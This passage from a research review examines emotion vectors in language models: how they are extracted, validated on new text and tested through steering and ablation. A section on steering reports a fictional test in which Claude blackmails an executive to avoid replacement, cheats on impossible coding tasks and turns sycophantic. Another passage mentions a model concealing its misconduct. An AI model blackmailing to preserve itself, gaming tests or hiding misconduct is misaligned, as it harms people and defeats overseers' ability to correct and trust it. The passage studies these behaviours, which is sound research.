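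However, these figures cover only the second component. Throughout the first 27 layers of Gemma 2 27B, arousal aligned better with the first or third component than with the second. The embeddings could therefore contain more information about arousal than the table shows. A fairer comparison would combine the same number of components at both points and test the result on emotions left out of the fit.

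The bag-of-words baseline is even simpler, because it uses no language model and describes each emotion only by the words in its stories. Hollowell used it as a comparison for his test, which maps one model's emotion vectors onto another's with a rotation. The test gave near-perfect results when both models were given the same stories. This could mean that the models had learned the same structure, or just that they had processed the same text.

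When the two models' vectors came from separate topics, the correct emotion ranked first in 87.1 to 91.8% of cases. The bag-of-words baseline matched emotions between the same two sets of topics with 87.7% accuracy in one direction and 88.3% in the other. Removing the single-word emotion names from the text made no difference.

Matching activations is harder than matching word counts. The rotation has to predict a different model's activations for emotions that weren't used to fit it, while the word counts on both sides use the same vocabulary. So the similar scores don't prove that the models add nothing to the words. But a high score on this test can't establish that two models share a deeper understanding of emotion, because counting words gives about the same accuracy.

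The objection has limits, because a model learns its embeddings in training, so a valence axis there is still something the model represents. The later layers may also do more than copy the valence already present in the words. From the embeddings to the main layer, the valence correlation rose by .24, to .72, and the arousal correlation rose by .49, to .67. These gains are better evidence about the layers than the final correlations are, and other studies should report them. But the layers could produce the gains either by adding information or just by making existing information account for more of the variation.

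### What an orderly arrangement can support

The checks on the 171 vectors are most useful when they fail. If "afraid" weren't near "scared", or if no leading component followed valence at any layer, a researcher should suspect mislabeled stories, a software error, too few examples or the wrong layer. Passing the checks makes these problems less likely for the set as a whole, and supports the modest claim that the vectors preserve many of the differences in meaning that people recognize between emotions.

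This check doesn't show that the vectors point in the right directions. As with the changes between layers discussed earlier, all 171 vectors could rotate together without affecting their cosine similarities, families or correlations with human ratings. This may have happened in Apertus-8B. Using stories the model had written itself, van der Ben and colleagues found that the valence directions from any two layers had a cosine similarity of at most .49 in absolute value, but the overall arrangement of the vectors stayed similar across the last ten layers. Some of the disagreement between the valence directions could be noise, since there were only nine stories per emotion.

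Comparing the first component with human ratings can also fail to reveal a confound. Suppose four emotions have valence ratings of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their true vectors are (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). If the more unpleasant stories are more often set at night, the measured vectors might be (−2, −1), (−1, −0.5), (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The first component then has a cosine similarity of only .89 with the true valence direction, but the emotions' positions along it still correlate perfectly with the ratings.

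To connect the arrangement to text outside the stories, Hollowell measured how strongly the readings of each pair of emotion vectors correlated across about 832,000 tokens from 723 natural documents. These correlations closely matched the vectors' cosine similarities, with an agreement of .907 over all pairs. He interprets this as evidence that the geometry carries over to natural text. But some agreement is automatic, because two similar vectors will give similar readings on almost any text. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' readings would exactly equal their cosine similarity, whether or not either vector represented an emotion.

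A good overall result doesn't guarantee that any single vector is accurate. One bad vector affects only 170 of the 14,535 pairs, about 1%, and could easily go unnoticed in an average. The standard ratings don't cover 126 of the emotions. Anyone who wants to use the vector for "vindictive" therefore has to test it directly, preferably on texts that differ in emotion but use nearly the same words.

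## Testing whether a vector responds to its concept in new text

The most direct way to test a vector is to measure how strongly it activates on text that wasn't used to extract it. The readings should rise where the emotion appears and stay low elsewhere. Searching a large collection of text for the highest readings is the weakest version of this test, because emotional passages differ from ordinary ones in many ways. Prompts that imply an emotion without naming it remove some of these differences, and prompts that are identical except for a number remove most of them.

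### The passages with the highest readings

Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude over text unrelated to the stories, including web text and chat conversations, and looked for the passages with the highest readings on each vector. They report that these passages illustrated the right emotion, but they show only selected snippets and give no success rate.

Hollowell repeated the search with Gemma 2 27B on 47,274 documents from the same four sources, or about 25.1 million tokens. He read the top passages and judged that they generally fit their emotions, except for "desperate" and "surprised". Most of the top passages for those two had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine appeared in both sets.

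He then looked at the token with the highest reading for each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), this token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or symbol, whitespace, or a function word such as "the". Across all the vectors' 20 highest peaks, 48.4% were tokens of these kinds. He did not judge whether the top tokens of the other 81 vectors fit their emotions, so the true share of misleading peaks is probably higher.

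Much of this would happen with any direction, because it comes from looking at extremes. When Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, 66.0% of their peaks fell on such tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in that comparison. The emotion vectors therefore do better than chance, but not by much.

Numerals were the largest group, with 36 vectors. One of the chat collections replaces people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1". In a passage that says NAME_1 was overjoyed, the search correctly finds a joyful passage, but the highest reading falls on the "1", which is the wrong token.

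Differences between similar emotions are also hard to see in the highest readings. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family have their highest peak on the same token of the same document. The top-20 lists for sixteen fear vectors have 320 entries in total but only 72 distinct peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 top passages. A list of top passages can therefore support the claim that a vector responds to fear, but not that it responds to being frightened rather than scared.

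Hollowell also checked whether the peak falls on the emotion's own word when the document contains it. Of the 3,420 top documents (20 for each vector), 148 contained the word, and the peak fell on it in 9 of those (6.1%). He takes this as further evidence that peaks are unreliable. The rate is low for a word detector, but it is far above chance. The documents he stored in full average about 1,150 tokens, so if the word occurs once, a randomly chosen token has a less than 0.1% chance of landing on it. It may be more informative that only 4% of the top documents contain the word, which is good evidence that the vectors aren't simply detecting the words they are named after.

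### Why the passage can be right and the peak wrong

Suppose an emotional passage has 100 tokens, and the emotion raises the reading at each token by 1. Each reading also fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the emotion, with a standard deviation of 2. If the fluctuations are independent, the average over the passage has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the increase of 1 stands out clearly from ordinary text. The highest single reading will be about 6, but 5 of those 6 units come from the fluctuation, so the average is a better measure of the emotion than the maximum.

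The extraction method makes this more likely because each vector comes from averages over many tokens, and nothing in the procedure ties the emotion to a particular token. Raw readings also grow with the length of the activation vector, which may be unusually large for some kinds of token. Hollowell did not save these lengths, so he could not check whether cosine similarity would have given better peaks.

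In earlier research, language models partly summarized the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names. He also suggests that if Gemma does the same, a peak on "NAME_1" could be where the model stores information about that person's mood. He proposes removing the emotion directions only at such tokens to see whether readings elsewhere get worse, but has not run the experiment. Under either explanation, when a display colors each token by its reading, the colored region is better evidence than the brightest token.

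The results look better when readings are averaged. Hollowell compared each vector's average reading on its own stories with its readings on the natural documents. The gap was at least 1.01 standard deviations of the natural-document readings for every vector, with a median of 2.08. It was largest for emotions with a distinctive style, such as "playful" (3.86) and "lazy" (3.85), and below 1.2 for general distress, such as "troubled", "upset" and "hurt".

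A gap of one standard deviation leaves a lot of overlap between story and ordinary readings. If the ordinary readings follow a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary tokens exceed the story average for the weakest vector, compared with about 2% for the median vector. A detector that used the weakest vector's story average as its threshold would flag about one in six ordinary tokens, or about 4 million in this collection.

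The vectors also came from these stories, so high readings on them are expected. Hollowell therefore calls the result a calibration of scale, not independent evidence that the vectors are valid. Stories by another writer would be a stronger test, especially if compared with stories about other emotions instead of ordinary text.

### The tokens a vector promotes

The logit lens, which shows the tokens a vector promotes, needs no new text. The top tokens should relate to the emotion. These are the top five for four of the vectors:

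| Emotion | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | desperate, desper, urgent, bankrupt, urg | desperate, desesper, desperation, 優しい, afford |
| Afraid | panic, trem, terror, paran, Terror | panic, panic, paranoia, Panic, Panic |
| Guilty | guilt, conscience, guilty, shame, blamed | guilt, carteles, irée, 졍, etl |
| Loving | treas, loved, ♥, treasure, loving | goofy, tenderness, 忽, corações, licate |

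Claude's lists are cleaner, but Gemma's also contain relevant words in several languages ("corações" is Portuguese for "hearts"). The "desperate" vector promotes the word "desperate" even though the prompt for the stories banned it, so the model must connect the situations in the stories with the word.

The lists depend on whether the emotion vector is rescaled first. Gemma rescales each activation before applying its output matrix, multiplying some entries by as much as 82. This works for a complete activation, but an emotion vector is a difference between averages, and rescaling it can amplify entries that have nothing to do with the emotion. When Hollowell applied the rescaling at his main layer, "guilt" dropped out of the top five for "guilty", so the table shows the lists without rescaling.

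He did include the rescaling when he measured how readability changes with depth. The emotion's own word had a median rank of about 23,700 among Gemma's 256,000 tokens at layer 22, 5,400 at layer 23 and 3,900 at layer 24. The arrangement of the emotions settles in the same part of the model. A rank of 3,900 is much better than the 128,000 expected by chance, but a stricter test would compare it with the same word's rank on the other 170 vectors, since any vector from emotional stories might promote emotion words in general.

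A good list shows that a vector points toward the right vocabulary, but not that the vector's readings rise when a person in a new text has the emotion.

### Prompts that imply an emotion

For a more controlled test, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages to Claude, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the "sad" message, the user's dog has died after 14 years. In the "desperate" one, a user who has been out of work for 18 months has just received an eviction notice. They took the activation at the colon before Claude's reply and computed its cosine similarity with each of the 12 emotion vectors. The similarity was generally high for the vector of the intended emotion. Vectors extracted from dialogues gave similar results to those extracted from stories on these messages (average r² = .66).

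The test has only one message per emotion, and some messages contain emotional language. The "loving" message includes "grateful", which is one of the 171 emotion words, and the user in the "guilty" message feels "terrible". All twelve messages raised the "loving" reading, even the one about a burglar, probably because readings at the colon partly reflect the sympathetic reply Claude was about to give.

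Hollowell tried the same messages on the untuned Gemma 2 27B and got a much worse result. He took a reading for each of the 171 vectors from the activation at the end of the user's message, and the correct vector had the highest reading for none of the twelve messages.

The vectors' different baselines seem to have been the main problem. Each vector overlaps to a different degree with the large component that all activations share. Suppose "playful" reads 50 on almost any text and "sad" reads 10. A message that raises "sad" to 20 and lowers "playful" to 45 is clearly sad, but "playful" still has the higher reading. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the twelve messages, the correct emotion was among the top 15 every time. Random rankings would place it there for about one message in eleven.

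He introduced this correction only after the first test had failed, so he treats the improved result as a clue rather than a finding. He also took his readings at a position that had worked less well in Claude. Even so, researchers should compare a vector's reading with the same vector's readings on other texts before comparing it with other vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues do this in a later experiment by expressing each reading relative to the mean and standard deviation of that vector's readings over more than 6,000 transcripts.

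### Prompts that differ only in a number

Words such as "burglar" or "eviction" can still hint at an emotion in a message that doesn't name one. To remove this clue, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changes. For example, the two Tylenol messages described earlier differ in a single digit of the dose.

The "terrified" reading was higher for the dangerous dose, and the difference was largest just before Claude's reply. Matching emotional words could not produce this difference, because both messages contain the same cheerful words. The model has to combine the number with the drug and the unit to recognize the danger.

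A large number could in principle raise the reading by itself. The two digits produced no clear difference in the early layers, which is evidence against this. A useful control would put the same numbers into a harmless sentence, such as one about walking 1,000 or 8,000 steps, and check whether the reading stays the same.

Another pair of messages tests whether an emotional context carries forward. In one, a user says that things in a marriage have been really "hard" lately; in the other, really "good". Both then describe an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the "happy" reading stayed higher in the "good" version throughout the party description, so the late-layer vector responds to more than the current word.

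### A classifier that passed its own test

The same team's classifier for a character's lasting emotion, described earlier, shows why the test text must come from a different source. It identified even hidden emotions with 76% accuracy, far above chance, on the 10% of dialogues that the team held back.

Despite that figure, the classifier failed on natural documents, where its readings were very low. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The held-back dialogues came from the same prompts and had the same quirks, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

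This failure shows that searching natural text can identify a vector that has excellent test scores but responds to nothing recognizable outside its own data. The story-based vectors passed the same check in both Claude and Gemma, although the search can't establish exactly what a vector represents.

Researchers can also apply this safeguard to earlier decisions, such as which layer to use. Khan and colleagues scored how well the Qwen vectors from each candidate layer recognized emotions in held-out Reddit comments and in a separate set of dialogues. They judged each layer by the lower of its two scores, so a layer that worked only on Reddit comments would not be chosen.

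### Test texts without emotion words

Twelve messages are too few to test a set of vectors properly. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short English texts. They include 192 vignettes that each convey one of eight strong emotions, such as rage, grief or admiration, without naming it or using close synonyms. Each emotion appears in six settings, such as financial betrayal or caregiving, with four vignettes per setting.

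Every vignette has a neutral counterpart with the same characters and objects and about the same length. In one rage vignette, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4% and the brother had co-signed the original account. Another 48 texts, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass, are vivid but unemotional. They are used to check whether a vector merely responds to rich detail.

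Keeman argues that earlier studies can't distinguish an emotion from the word for it, and includes the Claude stories in this criticism. The criticism is mistaken for those stories, because their prompt bans such words, but it applies to collections such as GoEmotions, in which many comments state the feeling outright.

Removing emotion words still leaves some clues in the vocabulary. A simple sentiment program that scores individual words found a clear difference between the emotional and neutral versions, because words such as "death" and "wrong" were more common in the emotional ones. A classifier trained on Reddit comments also rated the emotional versions as more emotional (.44 against .24, on a scale from 0 to 1). However, it identified the intended emotion in only 5.2% of cases, compared with 82.5% for texts with emotion words.

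Keeman takes this as proof that the emotion lies in the situation, not the words. It could also mean that some vignettes don't clearly convey one emotion. One psychologist wrote all of them, and the validation relies on software instead of human readers. Before using the set to judge a vector, researchers should ask people to name the emotion in each vignette.

In an earlier study, *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on a smaller version with 96 vignettes. Classifiers trained on the models' activations separated emotional from neutral vignettes perfectly in every model. They were worse at telling the eight emotions apart in the vignettes than in ordinary emotional text, though the drop seemed smaller in larger models. The score fell by 4.6 to 6.7% in the models with 1 billion parameters and by 1.1 to 1.9% in those with 8 or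 9 billion.

These results show that the models detect more than emotion words. They are weaker evidence of deeper understanding, because the situations still differ in vocabulary and the classifiers reached perfect scores in early layers, where activations mostly reflect individual words. The missing emotion words may not be the only cause of the fall in the eight-way score, since the two sets of texts also had different writers and topics.

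Neither study tests difference-of-means vectors, but the pairs in *AIPsy-Affect* would suit such a test well. For each of the 24 rage pairs, a researcher could subtract the neutral text's reading on the "enraged" vector from the emotional text's reading. If the pairs were independent and the vector were useless, at least 18 of the 24 differences would be positive only about 1% of the time. The "enraged" reading should also rise more than the readings on the grief and disgust vectors. If it doesn't, the vector may only be detecting that something bad has happened.

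### Emotions or situations

A text without emotion words still describes a situation, and a vector could respond to the situation instead of the emotion. Peiris (2026) develops this objection in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, which reports no new experiments but reinterprets the results Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Sonnet 4.5. The paper suggests that the model mainly represents features of its circumstances, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Emotion vectors would then capture some of these features, because people describe such circumstances in emotional language.

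The Tylenol result fits this account quite well. The user is cheerful, but the "terrified" reading follows the danger of the dose. Sofroniew and colleagues say the reading on the user's message reflects the model's assessment of the situation, not the emotion the user expresses.

Peiris also discusses an episode in which Mythos Preview worked on a proof that could not succeed. The "desperate" reading rose during the model's genuine attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented its final proof, which was wrong. According to Peiris, satisfaction with a wrong answer is odd if the vectors track emotions but natural if they track the stage of the task. This argument is not very convincing, because people are often satisfied with wrong answers too.

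Another result makes it harder to take the vectors' labels literally. When Anthropic measured emotion readings on tasks that its models preferred, the readings correlated with arousal at .35 to .43, but with valence at only −.14 to .22, depending on the model. Anthropic concluded that the readings showed heightened engagement rather than positive feeling.

A set of 171 emotion vectors can't measure anything perpendicular to all of them. Anthropic found a sparse-autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code whose ten nearest emotion vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it. Each therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Anthropic also studied episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its own misconduct, and for these it reported autoencoder features but no emotion readings.

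Peiris proposes adding emotion readings for those episodes. If the readings stayed flat, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss this kind of behavior. But flat readings wouldn't show that the vectors track situations, since concealment may not involve strong emotion.

A better test would hold the event constant and vary the character's reaction. For example, two tenants could receive the same eviction notice, with one frantically calling relatives and the other calmly putting the kettle on. If the "desperate" reading were equally high for both, the vector would mostly track the event. The story grid already holds the premise constant, but not the rest of the plot, so the vector could still be tracking the situation rather than the emotion.

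The two accounts also overlap, because having almost no options left is much of what makes a person desperate. A vector that represents the emotion concept should therefore respond to that situation as well. Accurate readings can't show which account is right either. In Qwen, the readings on eight emotion vectors predicted the sentiment of tweets with about 90% accuracy, but Khan and colleagues say their results don't establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism". Classifiers that used the whole activation were more accurate.

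### What the label "emotion" means

Nothing in the extraction procedure is specific to emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues expect it to work for hunger or soreness too. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) comes close to testing this. It uses a similar procedure with neutral-text cleaning to extract directions for pain, joy, anger and calm, and for the ocean, bread and music. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of .24 with joy, .16 with anger and at most .03 with the three topics. The surprising closeness of pain and joy may come from the neutral baseline, which leaves in whatever emotional sentences have in common. A successful extraction therefore shows that the model distinguishes a concept, which need not be an emotion.

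Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that Claude represents emotion concepts but object to the term "functional emotions", partly because they find the vectors too uniform. Brain-imaging research has not found a consistent pattern for each emotion, and the same emotion varies across people and situations. They therefore think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept than a state of fear.

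The premise of this argument is weaker than it seems, because the method averages activations into one vector per word and would do so even if the activations differed greatly between frightened scenes. The estimates given earlier suggest that the details of a single story contribute 10 to 20 times as much squared length as the shared emotion does. Much of that variation comes from plot and wording, so neither the variation nor the averaged vectors show whether fear itself varies in the model.

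Goldenberg and Gross's other reason is that human emotions reorganize thought. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's emotion representations change what it writes without such a reorganization, because the structure of its computation is fixed. A model does perform the same steps for every token, but what it attends to depends on its activations and could shift with an emotion. They are right that measuring such shifts would be more informative than finding another vector. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a middle position, crediting language models with a "limited but genuine" functional organization of emotion but not with an emotional character.

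Sofroniew and colleagues concede several of the differences. Claude has no body, its emotion vectors apply equally to the user, the assistant and fictional characters, and the readings follow the current passage instead of a lasting mood. They add that persistence may be the wrong standard for a model that can look up earlier text. They keep the term "functional emotions" because the representations influence what Claude does, and they take no position on whether it feels anything. Both sides therefore agree that the model represents emotion concepts, which is all the reading tests can support, but they disagree about how much a representation must do to count as an emotion.

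## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A model can contain information that has no effect on what it writes. Suppose fear adds (2, 1) to an activation, but the later layers use only the first entry to compute the next word. The direction (0, 1) then separates frightened texts from calm ones perfectly, yet adding or removing it doesn't change the output. A reading test can't reveal this, because it shows only that the information is there.

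Accurate readings don't require a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) followed the Claude study's protocol with plain word embeddings and found that their averages were enough to recognize emotions on new topics, although no later step in such a system uses the emotion.

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and observe the output. Steering adds the direction to the activations to test whether more of it is enough to change behavior. Ablation removes the direction to test whether the model depends on what was already there. The two tests can give different results. Steering can push activations to values they never reach in ordinary text, so it may produce an effect that plays no part in the model's normal behavior. Ablation can miss a real dependence if the model also stores the same information along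 another direction.

### Preferences among 64 activities

In an experiment on Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues compared what their vectors measure with what they cause. They wrote 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from helpful tasks to dangerous ones. For all 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked Claude which activity it would prefer and compared the model's scores for "A" and "B" as the next token. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are best known for ranking chess players by wins and losses. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

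Next, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words that described the activity. Across the activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at .71 and the "hostile" reading at −.74. These correlations don't show that the emotion vectors influence the choice, since an activity's appeal could affect the reading and the score separately.

For the causal test, the researchers split the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector to the tokens describing the activities in one group, left the other group alone, and repeated the comparisons. They added the vector across the middle layers, at half the length of a typical activation. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance against another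 would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

The team repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Vectors whose readings had tracked Claude's preferences more closely also changed those preferences more when added, with a correlation of .85. This is better evidence than the two large effects alone, because if adding a long vector merely confused the model, we wouldn't expect the effects to correlate with the earlier readings. The correlation may be somewhat higher than it would be for randomly chosen emotions, because the team selected the 35 to cover the range from strongly negative to strongly positive.

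The experiment also gives a real example of a direction that can be read but has little influence on the model. The readings predicted preferences about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A researcher who chose a layer by its readings alone could easily have picked one where steering does little.

However, the steering was strong enough that some of the 212-point increase may come from Claude losing track of what the activity was. The team also asked Claude to describe the activities while they steered it. At a strength of 0.3, steering with "blissful" led Claude to call defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength in the main experiment, the answer no longer mentioned fraud and was about making someone's day brighter. The team measured the effect at several strengths, and the results at the lower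 ones are easier to interpret.

### Steering misaligned behavior

The vectors also changed how Claude behaved in tests of misconduct, at about a tenth of that strength. In a fictional blackmail scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this test because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test. In the coding tasks with impossible requirements, they counted how often Claude cheated. The table gives the blackmail rate and the cheating rate on one of the coding tasks, both at a strength of 0.05.

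| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Adding "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtracting "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Subtracting "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Adding "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, changing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. The same change for "calm" lowered it from about 65% to 10%. In a separate test of sycophancy, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to agree with users' mistaken claims, while subtracting them made it harsher.

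These experiments used other emotion vectors as controls rather than random directions. "Happy" and "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate, so the increase with "desperate" can't come from unpleasantness in general or from merely adding a vector. The team also tested "deflection" vectors, extracted from dialogues in which a character hides an emotion, and found that they had little or no effect on blackmail.

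Random directions would be most useful for interpreting the decreases. To blackmail someone, the model must notice an opportunity, make a plan and write a suitable email, and almost any disturbance could interrupt that. Both "happy" and "sad" lowered the rate, which is compatible with this explanation. An increase from 22% to 72% is harder to explain as disruption, so it is better evidence that the direction matters.

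Steering can also change behavior in ways the blackmail rate doesn't measure. When the researchers subtracted "calm" at a strength of 0.1, Claude often told the whole company about the affair, which didn't count as blackmail. When they added "angry", the blackmail rate rose up to a strength of about 0.025 and fell at higher strengths, apparently because extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. Someone who measured only the blackmail rate at the highest strength would have concluded that anger makes the model safer.

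### Controls for a causal claim

Any large enough change to a model's activations will affect its output, so researchers usually compare the effect of a concept vector with that of random vectors of the same length. Xing and colleagues did this with emotion vectors extracted from photographs of faces. In one of their models, Qwen3-VL, adding an emotion vector raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by about 5, which multiplies its probability by roughly 140 to 210. Random vectors raised it by about 0.2, a factor of 1.2. On average, the emotion vectors also made the other five emotions less likely, but the random vectors did not.

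A concept vector should be compared with many random directions, because some have much stronger effects than others. With 50 of them, a concept vector that had no special effect would beat them all only about one time in 51. But even 50 random directions are fairly easy to beat, because they are nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the model uses. Vectors for other concepts, or vectors computed from shuffled labels, are stricter controls.

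Testing the vector at several strengths helps researchers distinguish a specific effect from general damage to the model. At low strengths, the effect should grow steadily as they add more of the vector and reverse when they subtract it. If the effect appears only at the highest strength, where the output is also garbled, it may be a result of general damage.

Researchers should check that steered text stays coherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, three raters who didn't know which way the model had been steered all agreed that the text had shifted toward joy or anger as intended. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity, which a program that counted angry words would have scored as a complete success.

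The test should also measure the model's output. Jeong reports that steering worked as expected in all nine small models tested, based on changes in the activation of the target emotion. Adding a vector can raise that activation directly, even if the model's writing doesn't change. The changes ranged from 17 to 7,591 at similar steering strengths, and Jeong attributes much of this range to how the models' activations are distributed rather than to how strongly they represent emotion.

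Ablation needs a different control, because removing one direction can take away much more of the activation than removing another. Activations often have a much larger component along a direction found from data than along a random one. For a fair comparison, researchers have to match how much of the activation they remove as well as the number of directions.

### Removing emotions from two Qwen models

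Khan and colleagues applied most of these controls to the sentiment judgments of their two Qwen models. In the steering test, the cleaned valence vector had a larger effect than any of the 50 random directions, and its effect grew steadily with strength. At strengths of 1, 2.5 and 5% of the activation's length, the vector moved the larger model's answers on tweets toward "positive" by 0.24, 0.60 and 1.21 units of log-probability. The most effective random direction moved them by 0.12, 0.30 and 0.59. All eight cleaned emotion vectors also moved the answers on tweets in the expected direction.

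These results show that the models respond to the directions, but not that they normally rely on them. To test whether they do, Khan and colleagues removed the emotion directions from the activations and measured how many of 600 tweets the models still classified correctly. The eight vectors span only seven dimensions because they add up to zero, so as a control they removed seven random dimensions. The table gives the results for the raw vectors.

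| | 0.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Points lost, emotion directions | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| Points lost, random directions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Squared length removed, emotion | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Squared length removed, random | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Extra points lost when the amounts are equal | 2.39 | 1.10 |

Removing the emotion directions seems to do 12 to 21 times as much damage as removing random ones, but it also removes 6 to 23 times as much of the activation. The researchers therefore repeated the test, removing only enough of each text's emotion component to match the size of the change from random removal. On average, this was roughly 40% of the component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one.

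The emotion directions still lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more in the smaller model (95% interval 1.21 to 3.67) and 1.10 points more in the larger (0.22 to 2.05). These differences equal about 14 and 7 of the 600 tweets. On a second dataset of film reviews, the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, or three to four reviews.

Khan and colleagues made eight such comparisons, across both datasets, both models, and raw and cleaned vectors. Making more comparisons increases the chance that at least one looks significant by accident, so they applied the Holm correction. All four results for tweets remained significant, though only narrowly in the larger model (p = .042 and .048). None of the four results for film reviews did. They call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had already examined the tweets in earlier tests.

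The matched test is mild because it leaves most of the emotion component in the activation, where the model may still be able to use it. It therefore doesn't show that most of the original loss of more than 9 points was an artifact. A stronger test would remove the emotion directions completely and compare the damage with that from removing other meaningful directions, such as topic or formality, that account for just as much of the activation. Khan and colleagues also recommend controls based on real data. For now, their results are moderate evidence that the models use these directions to judge tweets and weak evidence that they do so for film reviews.

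### Producing emotions on demand

Steering can be much more effective when the goal is to give the output an emotional tone. Wang and colleagues achieved a 91% success rate with their six emotion vectors in a test on 480 new events, or 2,880 combinations of event and emotion. They added the vector at the last token of the input in ten middle layers of LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, scaled each time to about 14% of the activation's length. The rate was 99.6% for happiness and at least 93% for anger, sadness, fear and disgust, but only 67.7% for surprise.

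These figures are probably somewhat too high. The rater, GPT-4o mini, only had to confirm the intended emotion rather than pick it from a list. A reply to good news may also sound happy without any steering, so the rate for unsteered replies would be a useful comparison.

The same method mostly failed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It produced happiness and surprise in about 93% of cases but the four negative emotions in less than 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes negative emotions harder to elicit. But when they told the model to reply with one of these emotions, it did so in 87 to 96% of cases, so the vectors, layers or steering strength may have been unsuitable for Qwen.

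The researchers also looked for the parts of the model that produce the emotion directions. They disabled the most relevant neurons and attention heads (which bring in information from earlier tokens) and compared the effect with that of disabling the same number of random ones. In Qwen, disabling two relevant neurons per layer lowered the emotion reading by 71 to 200 units, compared with 0.3 for random neurons.

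The control gave weaker support for attention heads. Disabling the most relevant head in each layer lowered the reading by 62 to 153 units, depending on the emotion, but disabling a random head lowered it by 129, which was a larger drop for five of the six emotions. Disabling the targeted heads had a larger effect than disabling random ones only when the researchers disabled several per layer. Without the control, even the 62-unit drop would have looked like evidence for a specialized emotion head.

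### When steering backfires

An average effect can hide many inputs on which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using Llama 2 7B Chat, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat and 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits and opinions. They steered the models on two-answer questions at seven strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and measured how much the preference for the intended answer changed as the strength increased. The effects varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, steering shifted the preference away from the intended answer on almost half the questions.

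Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked much better when the intended answer was "A", and others when it was "B", even though the researchers had balanced how often each letter was the intended answer. Balancing the examples removes a confound from the average, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector will work equally well on both kinds of question.

Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a correlation of .77. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. The model can also matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that the same procedure produced anger in 93% of cases in one model and 0.6% in another.

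Later work suggests that some of the failures come from how researchers extract the vectors. In Braun and colleagues' study, steering had the opposite of its intended effect less often when the training examples gave similar directions. Davarmanesh and colleagues greatly improved steering just by choosing a better token. Steering can still fail on some inputs with either change, so researchers who report a steering effect should also report the share of inputs on which it reversed.

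### A real effect with the wrong label

A strong and reliable effect doesn't show that the vector's label is exact. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents pleasantness and the second represents what distinguishes bliss from other pleasant emotions. If "blissful" is (3, 1), "cheerful" is (3, −1), and the model's preferences depend only on the first entry, adding either vector will change the preferences by the same amount. The experiment would show that pleasantness affects the preferences, but not that bliss has any effect beyond its pleasantness.

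Valence may largely explain the result of the preference experiment. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude rate how pleasant each emotion is. The ratings correlated at .76 with how closely each vector's readings tracked preferences, and the team concluded that valence explains much of the relationship. A direct test would be to remove the valence axis from the "blissful" vector, scale the remainder to the original length and steer again. If steering no longer changed the preferences, that would indicate that valence had caused the effect.

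Khan and colleagues' ablations have the same ambiguity. Between 41 and 67% of the squared length of their separate sentiment direction lay in the space spanned by the emotion vectors, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. Removing the emotion vectors therefore also removed much of the sentiment direction. The sentiment direction also steered the models' judgments more strongly than any valence vector did.

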